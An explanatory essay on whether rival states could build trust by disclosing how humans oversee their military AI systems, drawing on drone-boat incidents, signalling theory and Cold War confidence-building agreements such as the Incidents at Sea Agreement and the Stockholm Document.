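# Voluntary disclosure about the oversight of military AI as a confidence-building measure between rival powers

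## What would a state disclose about the oversight of its military AI, and why?

Rival states have long tried to lower the risk of an unwanted war by sharing information about their forces. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures, and some researchers and former officials now want to extend them to military artificial intelligence (AI). In one version of the idea, a state would tell its rival how people supervise its AI systems, but not what the systems can do. It would disclose who can authorise the systems to act, how engineers test them and how an operator stops them.

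Suppose an uncrewed vessel belonging to country A is patrolling waters that country B also claims. It turns toward one of B's frigates, speeds up and holds its course. The frigate's captain hails it by radio and gets no answer, because nobody is aboard. A commander in A may have ordered a close pass as a warning, the steering software may have failed, or the software may be working as its engineers wrote it, in a situation they never thought of. The captain cannot tell from the bridge which of these explanations is right, and has a few minutes to decide whether to shoot.

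*Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), raises the similar possibility of a collision between two countries' drone ships as a reason for Washington and Beijing to talk. Similar accidents have already happened. Reuters reported that during a US Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled and, while officials worked on the software, another smashed into its side and vaulted over its deck. Some weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. A person with direct knowledge blamed both episodes on a mix of software failure and human error. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the capsizing under an "inadvertent command", which fits neither "order" nor "malfunction" very well.

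In October 2026 an American carrier strike group deployed with a medium-sized uncrewed surface vessel for the first time. Navy spokespeople would not name the model (Vincent, *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*, 2026), but The Maritime Executive identified it as Seahawk, a prototype whose machinery can run for months without a crew (*Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*, 2026).

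Suppose A had told B some months earlier how it runs its vessels. An officer ashore watches each one and can take the helm. If the radio link drops, the vessel stops and broadcasts its position. It cannot fire without the officer's approval. A duty desk answers a certain telephone number day and night. The frigate's captain could now have someone ring the desk, and could compare the vessel's behaviour with the description. A vessel that had lost its link should have stopped, so one that is speeding up either has some other fault or is following an order. The captain might also hold fire a little longer, believing that a person has to approve each shot.

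The captain would still not know whether the officer ashore had ordered the run, whether A had told the truth, or whether A had changed the software last week. The disclosure could even make things worse, because the more firmly A has insisted that a human is always in charge, the harder it is for A to blame a malfunction afterwards and the more reason B has to see the approach as deliberate.

Information about supervision also has little to offer a state that objects to a vessel's presence, as an encounter in the Red Sea suggests. On 1 September 2022 an Iranian warship pulled two American Saildrones, small uncrewed sailing craft, out of the water, and gave them back the next morning. The U.S. Navy (2022) said they were unarmed and were taking unclassified photographs in an assigned patrol area at least four nautical miles from the nearest traffic lane. Iran's navy said it had found them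 "abandoned" and had acted to prevent accidents, according to statements collected by Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation. According to an analysis from the Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy, Iran's story of a drifting Saildrone is highly improbable because the craft are built to cross open sea on their own. If Iranian sailors did take them for derelicts, prior notice of how they operate would have helped. But within days Iran's chief of staff announced that his navy would not tolerate foreign uncrewed craft on its routes at all.

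### Confidence-building, arms control and verification

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, usually voluntary and without enforcement, that makes a state's military activity easier for others to understand and so lowers the risk of war by mistake. States can take such steps alone, in pairs or in larger groups. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that CBMs do not remove the causes of a conflict and need not restrict a country's development or adoption of AI.

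CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), one of the fuller treatments of CBMs for military AI, defines arms control as agreements to forgo developing, fielding or using certain weapons, or certain features of them. An arms control treaty might cap the number of armed drone vessels that A and B may own, whereas a CBM would let A build as many as it liked but have A tell B something about how it runs them. Verification is separate from both and means that another party checks whether what a state has disclosed is true, for example by sending inspectors to watch A cut the radio link and see whether the vessel stops. Most CBMs include little verification. Puscas considers this a real weakness, but adds that states have at times joined CBMs because the measures are voluntary and non-binding.

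In practice, CBMs overlap with verification and arms control. CNAS uses a list of four kinds of CBM from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins: sharing information, allowing inspections and observers, setting "rules of the road" for military operations, and limiting the readiness and operations of forces. Inspection is a form of verification, and limits on operations come close to arms control, though they restrict what forces do rather than which weapons they own.

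Disclosure about oversight can take several forms. In a declaration, A states a rule, publicly or to B alone, such as that its vessels will fire only if fired upon. Some states have described their practices in this way to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. With advance notification, A tells B that its vessels will exercise in a given area next week. In a data exchange, A and B regularly swap information in an agreed format, such as a yearly list of vessel classes and how each is supervised. With observation, B's officers attend an exercise or a trial. An incident channel is an agreed line that one government can use to warn or question another about an accident or an unexplained event. None of these forms depends on AI, and the first European CBMs, in the 1970s, consisted of exchange of information, notification and observation.

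### Oversight and capability

The oversight architecture of a military AI system is the set of rules, people, procedures and technical features by which a state keeps the system under human authority. For the vessel, its parts might look like this:

| Part | What A might tell B |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | Only an officer above a certain rank can approve the use of a weapon. |
| Legal review | Military lawyers examine each class of vessel before it enters service, and again after a major change. |
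| Testing | No vessel sails before it has passed trials with a broken radio link and in crowded waters. |
| Limits on time, area and targets | Every mission has an end time and a boundary, and the vessel may not engage crewed ships. |
| Shutdown | The operator can halt the vessel at any time, and it stops by itself if it loses contact. |
| Records | The vessel logs its sensor data, its software's choices and the operator's commands. |
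| Investigation | An office outside the operating unit examines every accident, and sister vessels stay in port until it reports. |

Governments already disclose some of this. The United States promotes strict legal review of new weapons but does not disclose its reviews of particular weapons, CNAS notes. On records, the 2023 US Political Declaration on military AI, as quoted in Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), calls for methods, data sources and documentation that a state's own defence personnel can audit, but rivals get no such access. As for investigations, Reuters found that the Pentagon unit running the tests suspended a contract with a software supplier after the 2025 collision. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause, so a foreign navy relying on official statements would have learned almost nothing.

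Shutdown is awkward to disclose because states give vessels autonomy partly so that they can carry on when they cannot reach their controllers, and nobody can recall them during that time. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises this problem for the new carrier deployments, in which the enemy might sink the ship that controls the drones. A state making a frank disclosure would have to explain what the drones would do then.

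Capability is what the system can do: its range, top speed, accuracy and sensor range, and how many such systems the state owns. A can tell B that an officer must approve every shot without revealing how far the gun can fire, but oversight and capability are not always so easy to separate. B can infer something about endurance from a time limit on missions, and if A promises that a vessel stops when it loses contact, B learns that jamming the radio will stop it. Colin Kahl, an American member of an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue on military AI, makes the general point in a response to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. He argues that the transparency needed to build confidence may expose weaknesses, or seem to, and so discourage one or both sides. He suggests exchanging testing principles and documented processes, "not code".

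### Why AI is harder to show than a tank

States can count tanks by satellite and send inspectors to look into missile silos, but no one can read the software in an AI-enabled weapon from outside, and the software matters most for control. Kahl thinks it is extremely difficult even to tell which drones or satellites contain AI. A state could mark its autonomous systems with paint, lights or a radio signal, but the marking could be false. CNAS, which suggested such markings, warned that a signal the rival trusts but misunderstands could be as dangerous as no signal, or more dangerous.

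Software also changes faster than hardware. A new tank takes years to appear and looks different from the old one, but an update can change overnight how a vessel reacts to a nearby warship without altering its hull. A description of the vessel's behavior that was accurate in spring may therefore be false by summer, though nobody lied. Even visible equipment can reveal little. Seahawk was unarmed when the US Navy received it in 2021, and The Maritime Executive found no public details of its configuration for the 2026 deployment, only the acting Navy secretary's remark, "Imagine having more guns out there".

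A photograph of an officer at a console cannot show whether the officer has the time, information or authority to refuse what the machine proposes. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the same dialogue as Sisson and Kahl, stresses this problem in systems that their owners describe as having a human "in the loop" (the machine waits for approval) or "on the loop" (a person watches and can step in). He writes that in many of them the human role amounts to formal approval or symbolic oversight. He concludes that states must be able to demonstrate human control, not just assert it.

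B can see whether the vessel keeps its distance but cannot inspect its code. For that reason, CNAS thought rules about conduct were more promising for autonomous systems than rules about programming. But watching the vessel helps only if B knows what behaviour to expect, and B learns little from it about what the vessel would do in a situation that has not yet come up.

### Three routes to an unintended war

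The first route is accident. Early in 2026 the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report, according to a CNN investigation described in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). An analyst had relied on a chatbot that misidentified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely and stopped the operation, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. CNN's sources also said that US forces have no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection.

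No disclosure to Beijing would have caught that error. If disclosure helps prevent accidents, it does so indirectly. A government that has to describe its checks may discover that it lacks them, and a rival that knows how a system reacts can avoid setting it off. CNAS gives the example of a state announcing that its autonomous ship will fire back if fired on. Small accidents matter more when events move quickly. An article in China-US Focus argues that fighting at machine speed could outpace commanders and turn an isolated incident into a confrontation that neither side can contain.

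Misread intent is the second route, and the one where the case for disclosure looks strongest to me­chanically minded planners and diplomats alike.

 

Sisson traces an AI-related military crisis to either a technical failure or a government's decision to use a system, and the second includes accidental or unauthorised uses. The affected state sees only what the machine did. Correll (2023) reported in *USS Mason takes down drone for at least the second time* that the American destroyer shot down an attack drone heading toward it in December 2023, and that officials said afterwards they were not sure the ship had been the target. Human forces create the same uncertainty, since a pilot or captain can also exceed orders, but autonomy adds the possibility that no person intended the act.

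Lost contact makes this worse at the end of a war. If A and B agree a ceasefire, one of A's drones that is still out of radio reach could attack the next morning. CNAS compares this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after their governments had signed a peace treaty, because the news travelled slowly. If A had told B beforehand that some of its systems stay out of contact for up to a day, B would have a reason to wait before calling the attack a betrayal. B would also have to consider that A might be using this explanation to cover a deliberate attack.

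The third route is a race to cut human checks, which can start without an incident. State A suspects that state B has dropped human approval to gain a few seconds in combat. A cannot verify this, and being slower could lose it a battle, so it drops its own approval step or shortens its testing. B notices or guesses this and does the same, though both may have preferred to keep the checks. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made faster decisions, even bad ones. CNAS calls the likely result a "race to the bottom" on safety, and suggests that similar pressure may have hastened the use of poison gas in the First World War.

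Credible assurance that B still requires human approval would remove A's reason for dropping its own requirement, but only insofar as that reason is fear of B. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that the US National Security Strategy of 2025 promises American dominance in autonomous weapons and that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 set out a strategy for accelerating military AI. A government that wants the faster weapon for its own sake will not slow down when it learns that its rival has been careful, and may see a chance to get ahead.

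## Why would a rival believe a voluntary disclosure?

If A tells B that an officer must approve every shot A's drone vessels fire, B will wonder whether A would say so even if it weren't true. It very likely would. If A's navy had dropped the approval step to save a few seconds, it would still want B's captains to hold their fire and B to keep its own approval step. A state with weak oversight therefore has much the same reason to claim strong oversight as a state that has it, and both can make the claim without giving anything up. Political scientists call such statements cheap talk. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, treats private diplomatic assurances as a standard example.

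Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives an idea of how little B learns. Suppose B starts out thinking it equally likely that A does and does not keep a human approving each strike, a prior belief of 0.5. A state that keeps the approval step declares it with probability 0.95. A state that has dropped the step makes the same declaration with probability 0.80. After hearing the declaration, B should believe that A keeps the step with probability

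(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 0.54.

Suppose A instead makes a disclosure that is harder to fake, which a state without the approval step would make only 20% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.475 / 0.575, or about 0.83. An honest state is just as likely to make either disclosure, so B learns more from this one only because fewer dishonest states would imitate it.

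| What A does | B's belief, starting from 0.5 | B's belief, starting from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the cheap declaration | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Makes the costly disclosure | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Stays silent when a declaration was cheap | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Stays silent when disclosure was costly | 0.06 | 0.01 |

These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. Still, a very suspicious rival remains suspicious even after the burdensome disclosure. Silence also hurts A more than the easy declaration helps it, because nearly every careful state in the example speaks up. If careful states often stayed silent for reasons of their own, B could infer much less from silence.

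How strongly B must believe A before trusting it depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Say B is deciding whether to keep its own approval step, and wrongly trusting A would do B four times as much harm as wrongly suspecting A. B should then trust A only if its belief is above 0.8, a level the costly disclosure reaches but the declaration does not. If both mistakes would do equal harm, the threshold is 0.5 and B hardly needed the disclosure. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) makes the same point about states, arguing that those able to survive being cheated can wait and see what the other side does. B would have less time to wait when facing a weapon that acts in seconds.

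### What makes a signal informative

Jervis describes a security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself often make other states less safe. He argues that the dilemma eases a good deal when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, because states that are content with things as they are can then recognise each other by what they buy. He mentions Woodrow Wilson's idea of arming merchant ships only with guns at the stern, so that they could not start a fight. The equivalent for AI oversight would be a visible feature that only supervised vessels have. A lock on the gun that a sailor has to remove by hand before a mission would qualify, but approval through software would not, because it leaves no visible sign on the vessel.

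Jervis also recommends splitting one large exchange into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has done its part before risking more. A could first share the telephone number of its duty desk, then give notice of exercises, and wait until B had offered something comparable before explaining what its vessels do when they lose contact.

The usual vocabulary for costly signals comes from Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. He distinguishes leaders who sink costs, by doing something expensive at the outset such as mobilising troops, from leaders who tie their hands, by arranging to suffer later if they do not follow through. The later suffering usually takes the form of "audience costs", meaning punishment by voters or other domestic audiences. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that the two types differ in both the timing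 of the cost and whether it depends on the state's later conduct, which leaves room for two more types. For A's vessels, the four might look like this:

| Type of cost | When A pays | Does the cost depend on A's later conduct? | A possible equivalent for AI oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | A stages an expensive trial at sea for B's officers. |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, A pays only if it breaks its word | A publicly makes it a crime to fire without an officer's approval. |
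| Installment | Later | No | A commits itself to staffing the duty desk day and night for ten years. |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, A recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | A trains enough watch officers for the whole fleet, which pays off only if it uses them. |

Quek then tested how credible people found each type. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs improved credibility only when they were high. Reducible costs improved it even when they were low, which is mildly encouraging for the case of the watch officers. But his examples are mostly of states showing they are willing to fight, and reassurance seems harder.

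A dishonest state may also be willing to pay for a disclosure. Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs cannot distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one if the aggressive one expects to gain enormously by lulling its rival. They have in mind AI that could overturn the balance of power, which nobody expects a patrol vessel to do. But a navy that thought unsupervised vessels would win it the opening battle could still easily justify the price of one trial at sea.

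Tied hands have a different weakness, since they depend on an audience to punish a broken promise. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, doubts that voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival, because many voters are hawkish and may approve. He cites experiments that found audience costs to be weaker for assurances than for threats, or absent. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei that suggests the opposite, so the question is open. AI oversight adds a further problem, because an audience can punish only what it finds out about. If A removes the approval step in a classified software update, neither its voters nor its allies will know. A private disclosure to B has no audience other than B.

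In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argues that two trustworthy states can reassure each other by taking risky steps if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks for the sake of cooperation. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* describes laboratory experiments based on Kydd's model. The results strongly supported the direction of the effects he predicted, but that alone does not show how often cooperation follows.

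Yoder points out that a credible signal has to harm a dishonest sender, but not necessarily an honest one. A bare description of oversight can easily do the reverse. Suppose A reveals something B could exploit, such as the fact that its vessels stop when they lose contact. If A is honest, it has exposed its fleet to jamming. If A is lying, the vessels carry on regardless, so A has risked nothing and may even have tricked B into relying on its jammers. To satisfy Kydd's condition, A would have to do something that a liar would be afraid to do, such as letting B's officers choose when a vessel loses its link and watch what happens.

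Even a signal that convinces B today may not convince it for long. Jervis observes that leaders cannot bind their successors, and Patell and Guest call the same problem a "type shift", in which the signal was honest but the state that sent it has since changed. A new minister or a software update can remove an approval rule. This favours installment costs and repeated contact over a single grand gesture.

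### When openness endangers the discloser

A disclosure detailed enough to convince B may also help B fight A. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, base a theory of arms control on this trade-off. Arms races waste money that both sides could save by agreement, and a state could prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect. Coe and Vaynman argue that states seldom allow such inspections because inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn where a base is weak and what else it holds.

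In their model one state can arm and the other can monitor it. Let τ (tau) be the chance that monitoring catches a secret arming effort in a given period. The first state will keep to the deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

The left side is what the state expects to lose by cheating. S is the total gain from having a deal, so it is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. The state loses that reward if its effort produces a weapon, which happens with probability λ and is always noticed, or if monitoring catches the effort before it succeeds. On the right, W is what the state could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapon, V is what it would get under punishment, and k is the cost of the effort. δ discounts the next period's gains and losses.

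This inequality sets a minimum level of openness, τ_min. Above a maximum level, τ_max, the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. Where spying alone is not enough, a deal is possible if and only if τ_min ≤ τ_max. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

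Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government expected the United States to use the access to help overthrow it. The inspections never reassured Washington, and this failure contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for fear of revealing its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general arms limits without inspections. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count without the owners' cooperation.

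The upper limit in this condition also applies to voluntary disclosure. Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a form of openness and note that a rival may infer from them things the reporting state meant to hide. The lower limit has a different meaning here. A has not agreed to give up a weapon and B has offered no reward that it could take back, so there is no deal to fail, and A can always find something harmless to disclose. τ_min is replaced by the amount of openness needed to change B's behaviour, for example by lifting its belief above 0.8. When the openness required exceeds τ_max, arms control negotiators cannot agree on a treaty, but a state that discloses voluntarily can still publish a statement that is safe to make and does not persuade its rival.

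How often this happens should depend on what A wants to prove. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be severe for things that are small, quick to produce or hard to tell from civilian goods, such as cyber weapons, but not warships. Military software is similar to cyber weapons in these respects. They also expect it to be severe where other secrets are "colocated" with the thing under inspection. Here oversight has an advantage over weapons, because A can name the officer who approves a shot without showing B the gun. But proving that the gun cannot fire without that officer may require letting B's engineers inspect the fire-control software, which contains many of A's other secrets. CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a report on signalling in AI from a Georgetown University research centre, also lists tension between transparency and security among the drawbacks of costly signals.

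Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never raises a false alarm. This assumption fits autonomous weapons badly, because a vessel whose steering has failed can look exactly like one that nobody is supervising. B might therefore accuse A of lying when A's only fault was a software bug.

### The case for staying opaque

Disclosure is usually riskier for the weaker side. If a navy with twenty drone vessels reveals that they stop when they lose contact, a stronger rival can plan to jam all twenty. If the stronger navy reveals the same weakness, it still has other ships to fall back on. A promise from the stronger side not to exploit the information offers little reassurance, because it could make the same promise while planning to break it.

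Doubt can also protect a weak state. Suppose B does not know whether A's drones would keep fighting after B had destroyed A's headquarters. That possibility may deter B from attacking. If A convinces B that no drone fires without an officer's approval, B also learns that it could stop the drones from firing by killing or isolating the officers. This objection to disclosure grows stronger as the disclosure becomes more persuasive.

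A weak state that is growing stronger also gets less credit for openness. Yoder argues that rising states have strong reason to look cooperative while they are still vulnerable, whatever they intend to do later, and that their rivals know this. His example is China in the early 2000s, whose cooperative behaviour American observers found hard to interpret because a hostile China would have behaved the same way. Such a state would suffer the full loss of security from disclosure and gain relatively little trust.

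Coe and Vaynman argue that disclosure carries an additional risk for closed political systems. An inspector or a detailed report adds little where a free press already covers the armed forces, but where the government controls the press, the same access can reveal corruption or dissent in the ranks, which the leadership may want to hide from its own citizens as much as from foreigners. The recent call for openness between Washington and Beijing came from the side that considers itself ahead, which may not be a coincidence. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said it was very important for the world's two leading AI powers to become less opaque to each other and ranked the United States first and China second.

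These are strong arguments for hiding how a weapon behaves under attack, but weaker ones for hiding everything about its supervision. A state can refuse to discuss what a weapon does when it loses its communications link and still explain who investigates accidents. Secrecy can also be dangerous. Iraq's fear of inspection may have been reasonable, but its secrecy helped bring about the invasion it feared. At sea, a captain who suspects that nobody is in charge of an approaching vessel has more reason to shoot first.

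### What an unbelieved disclosure can still do

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) presents a model in which statements between adversaries can change what each believes about the other's intentions, even though making them carries no direct penalty. In the model, a state that feels threatened can respond by arming, finding new allies or striking first, which gives other states a reason not to make threats lightly. A claim to careful supervision provokes no such response, so the model is of limited help in explaining why a rival would believe one.

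The economists Crawford and Sobel showed that cheap talk can be more precise the more closely the two sides' interests agree, a finding Trager also discusses in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*. A has no reason to give B a false telephone number for its duty desk, since both want the call to get through if a vessel goes astray, but A may have reason to lie about whether an officer approves each shot. B should therefore trust the parts of a disclosure that help both sides avoid an accident more than the parts that make A look good.

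Lying may also be harder than it looks. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) uses a formal model to show that a state can reassure others simply by keeping up a cooperative public account of itself, because a hostile state has to spend resources hiding how its real policy differs. If A falsely claimed that officers approve every shot, it might have to train crews in one procedure, write another into its public manuals and hope that no officer talked. If this reduced the chance of a false declaration from 0.80 to 0.50, B's belief after the declaration would be about 0.66, without any inspection. The effect would be smaller in a state that is good at keeping secrets.

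Even if B believes none of the disclosure, the exchange could still clarify what the terms mean. "Human approval" might refer to a decision about each shot or to one signature before a week-long patrol, and B cannot ask which until A has used the phrase. The officials who exchange the documents also learn whom to call. Patell and Guest doubt that diplomacy alone can reassure a frightened rival, but they value it because it gives states the meetings and channels to negotiate costlier signals. Repeated contact also gives each side fresh evidence on whether the other's aims have changed.

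A disclosure also lets B check A's conduct against A's claims. Suppose A says that its vessels stop when they lose contact. B thinks there is a 0.54 chance that A enforces this rule, and expects vessels that lose contact to stop 99% of the time if A does and 60% of the time if it doesn't. If B then sees three separate vessels lose contact and stop, its belief that A enforces the rule should rise to about 0.84, roughly what the costly disclosure achieved in the earlier example. Seeing one vessel sail on would lower that belief sharply. Without the disclosure, B might have drawn no conclusion from three drifting vessels. However, this method works only for conduct that B can observe, and in peacetime B might watch A's vessels for years without seeing whether an officer has to approve a shot.

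## What did Cold War confidence-building measures reveal, and did they work?

From 1963 onwards, the United States and the Soviet Union shared information about their missiles, ships and armies, much as A might share information with B about its software. Lonergan draws on this history for guidance on what Washington and Beijing could do about AI. The two superpowers mostly told each other where and when their forces would move. They seldom described how they kept those forces under control, and the 1971 agreement that came closest to this did not require either side to explain anything.

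| Measure | What a state disclosed | To whom | When it applied | How the others could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Whatever its leader chose to explain | The other superpower | In an emergency | Only with their own intelligence |
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | Nuclear accidents, strange objects on warning screens, some missile tests | The other superpower | When an event could risk nuclear war, or a test missile would fly beyond national territory towards the other side | Only with their own intelligence |
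| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | A ship's intended manoeuvres, and exercises dangerous to traffic | Ships nearby, and the other navy | On and over the high seas | By watching |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Purpose, size, place and time of manoeuvres | 34 other states | Over 25,000 troops, 21 days ahead | Through observers, if invited |
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | The same in more detail, and a yearly calendar | 34 other states | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, 42 days ahead | Through observers from 17,000 troops, and inspections |
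| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | Date, launch area and impact area | The other superpower | Every launch of a long-range missile from land or submarine, 24 hours ahead | By radar and satellite |
| Vienna Document, 2011 edition | Forces, budgets, weapons plans and exercises | 56 other states | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, 42 days ahead; forces every year | Through observers from 13,000 troops, inspections and visits to units |

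### Messages between capitals

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the White House and the Kremlin took hours to arrive. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which carried typed text instead of voice. Neither side had to disclose anything over it. The line proved useful on 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, when Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. American aircraft took off from a carrier in the Mediterranean, and President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over the hotline that they were going to investigate. Moscow then had an innocent explanation to compare with what its own forces could see. The duty desk would serve the same purpose in the case of B's frigate.

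In the 1971 agreement each side made an early promise about oversight, undertaking to maintain and improve its arrangements against the accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. But each would do so "as it deems necessary", and neither had to describe the arrangements, such as the locks on its warheads or the number of officers who had to agree to a launch. The duty to warn the other side was more concrete. Each side had to report an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, or unidentified objects detected by its warning systems, if the event could create a risk of nuclear war.

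Each government judged for itself whether an event was serious enough to report. In November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computers of the American warning system, which falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack. The story reached the press, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that such errors were extremely dangerous. Washington rejected the complaint. This failure in the supervision of an automated military system came eight years after both sides had promised to guard against accidents. The exchange seems to have produced more irritation than reassurance.

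### Rules for ships

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, sometimes pointing guns at each other or cutting across each other's bows. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in May 1967. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American carrier. The two governments then negotiated an agreement on such encounters. They signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972, and it took effect the same day, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* (1972).

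The agreement required ships watching a foreign formation to keep far enough away not to hamper it. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Captains had to signal their intentions with agreed signals, and each navy had to broadcast a radio warning, normally three to five days ahead, of any activity that would endanger ships or aircraft. The agreement set no minimum distance between ships. Captains could see and photograph what the other side's captains did, but there was no other monitoring. Naval attachés handled complaints, and officers of both navies met every year to review them. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships.

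The agreement set out what normal behaviour looked like, so that a captain could recognise a departure from it as significant. It did not require either navy to disclose how many ships it had or what their weapons could do. CNAS preferred this kind of rule about conduct for autonomous systems.

The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement seems to have worked quite well. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The evidence is largely testimony from officials who had reason to be pleased with their agreement. Relations between the two countries had also improved around 1972, which may itself have reduced incidents. But relations deteriorated after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and the two navies still kept meeting and mostly kept to the rules. If better relations alone had caused the fall in incidents,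 incidents should have risen again when relations worsened.

Two later collisions show the limits of the agreement. In March 1984 a Soviet submarine came up under the American carrier *Kitty Hawk* in the Sea of Japan. The rules did little for submerged submarines, which captains could not see or signal to. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, off Crimea. The Americans believed they had a right to pass through those territorial waters, and the Soviet Union disagreed. Each side understood the other's intentions, as Iran probably did with the Saildrones in the Red Sea.

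### From voluntary notice to inspection

An army gathering for an exercise looks much like one gathering for an invasion. In 1975 the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania signed the Helsinki Final Act, a broad political settlement that was not legally binding. Its section on CBMs, the *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament*, put notice of manoeuvres on a "voluntary basis". According to the history accompanying the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986), states would announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops 21 days ahead. For the Soviet Union, this applied only to manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European borders. States could also choose to announce smaller exercises and invite observers.

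The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in September 1981, when the Soviet Union held a very large exercise, Zapad-81, near Poland during the political upheaval there. It announced the exercise but left out some of the required information. The Reagan administration later called this a violation, but the United States had no right to inspect the exercise.

The Helsinki measures also applied only to troops in the field. In November 1983 NATO staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in a command exercise called Able Archer. Historians disagree about how much it alarmed Moscow, but some Soviet officials seem to have feared that it was cover for a real attack. Few troops moved, so the exercise was well below the threshold for notification. These officials were worried by a change in how NATO rehearsed decisions, which nobody had found a way to measure.

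In Madrid, between 1980 and 1983, the same states agreed to negotiate stronger measures that would be militarily significant, politically binding and verifiable, and would cover Europe as far as the Urals. The talks opened in Stockholm in January 1984, and within a week NATO proposed a package that included 45 days' notice, observers and on-site inspection. The U.S. Department of State recalls that the first eighteen months went mostly on an argument about purpose, because the Soviet Union and its allies preferred general declarations. A deal became likely only in late summer 1986, when Moscow indicated that it would accept inspection. *Europe Security Pact Approved*, a Los Angeles Times report on the last days of bargaining, describes how NATO gave way on the size of exercise that would count, though its military advisers did not think this would make much practical difference. *Accord at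 Stockholm*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls the result the first arms control agreement since the 1979 SALT II treaty on nuclear weapons.

The OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986) allowed a state that doubted another's compliance to request an inspection of a specific area on the other's territory, giving its reasons. The other state had to agree within 24 hours and could not delay the visit by disputing those reasons. Up to four inspectors could enter the country within 36 hours of the request and had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both. They brought their own maps, cameras and binoculars, travelled with an escort, and sent their report to every participating state.

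No state had to accept more than three such inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. The United States could therefore count on only two days a year of inspecting Soviet territory, but it could make better use of them by using satellites to help choose where to send the inspectors. The possibility of an inspection also made it risky to announce 12,000 troops and field 30,000.

The host could keep inspectors out of sensitive points and defence installations, and inspectors had no right to look inside military vehicles, aircraft or ships. An inspector could count 300 tanks in a forest without learning how thick their armour was. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the host could prove compliance with less openness than would have endangered it, because troops can be counted from outside without exposing most military secrets.

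Ordinary observation was even less intrusive. A state hosting an exercise of 17,000 or more troops had to invite two observers from each state, brief them every day and let them talk to commanders and soldiers. Observers could use their own binoculars once the host had examined them. Observation was meant to let them confirm that the exercise was "non-threatening in character", a judgement about intent that a map and a headcount only partly support.

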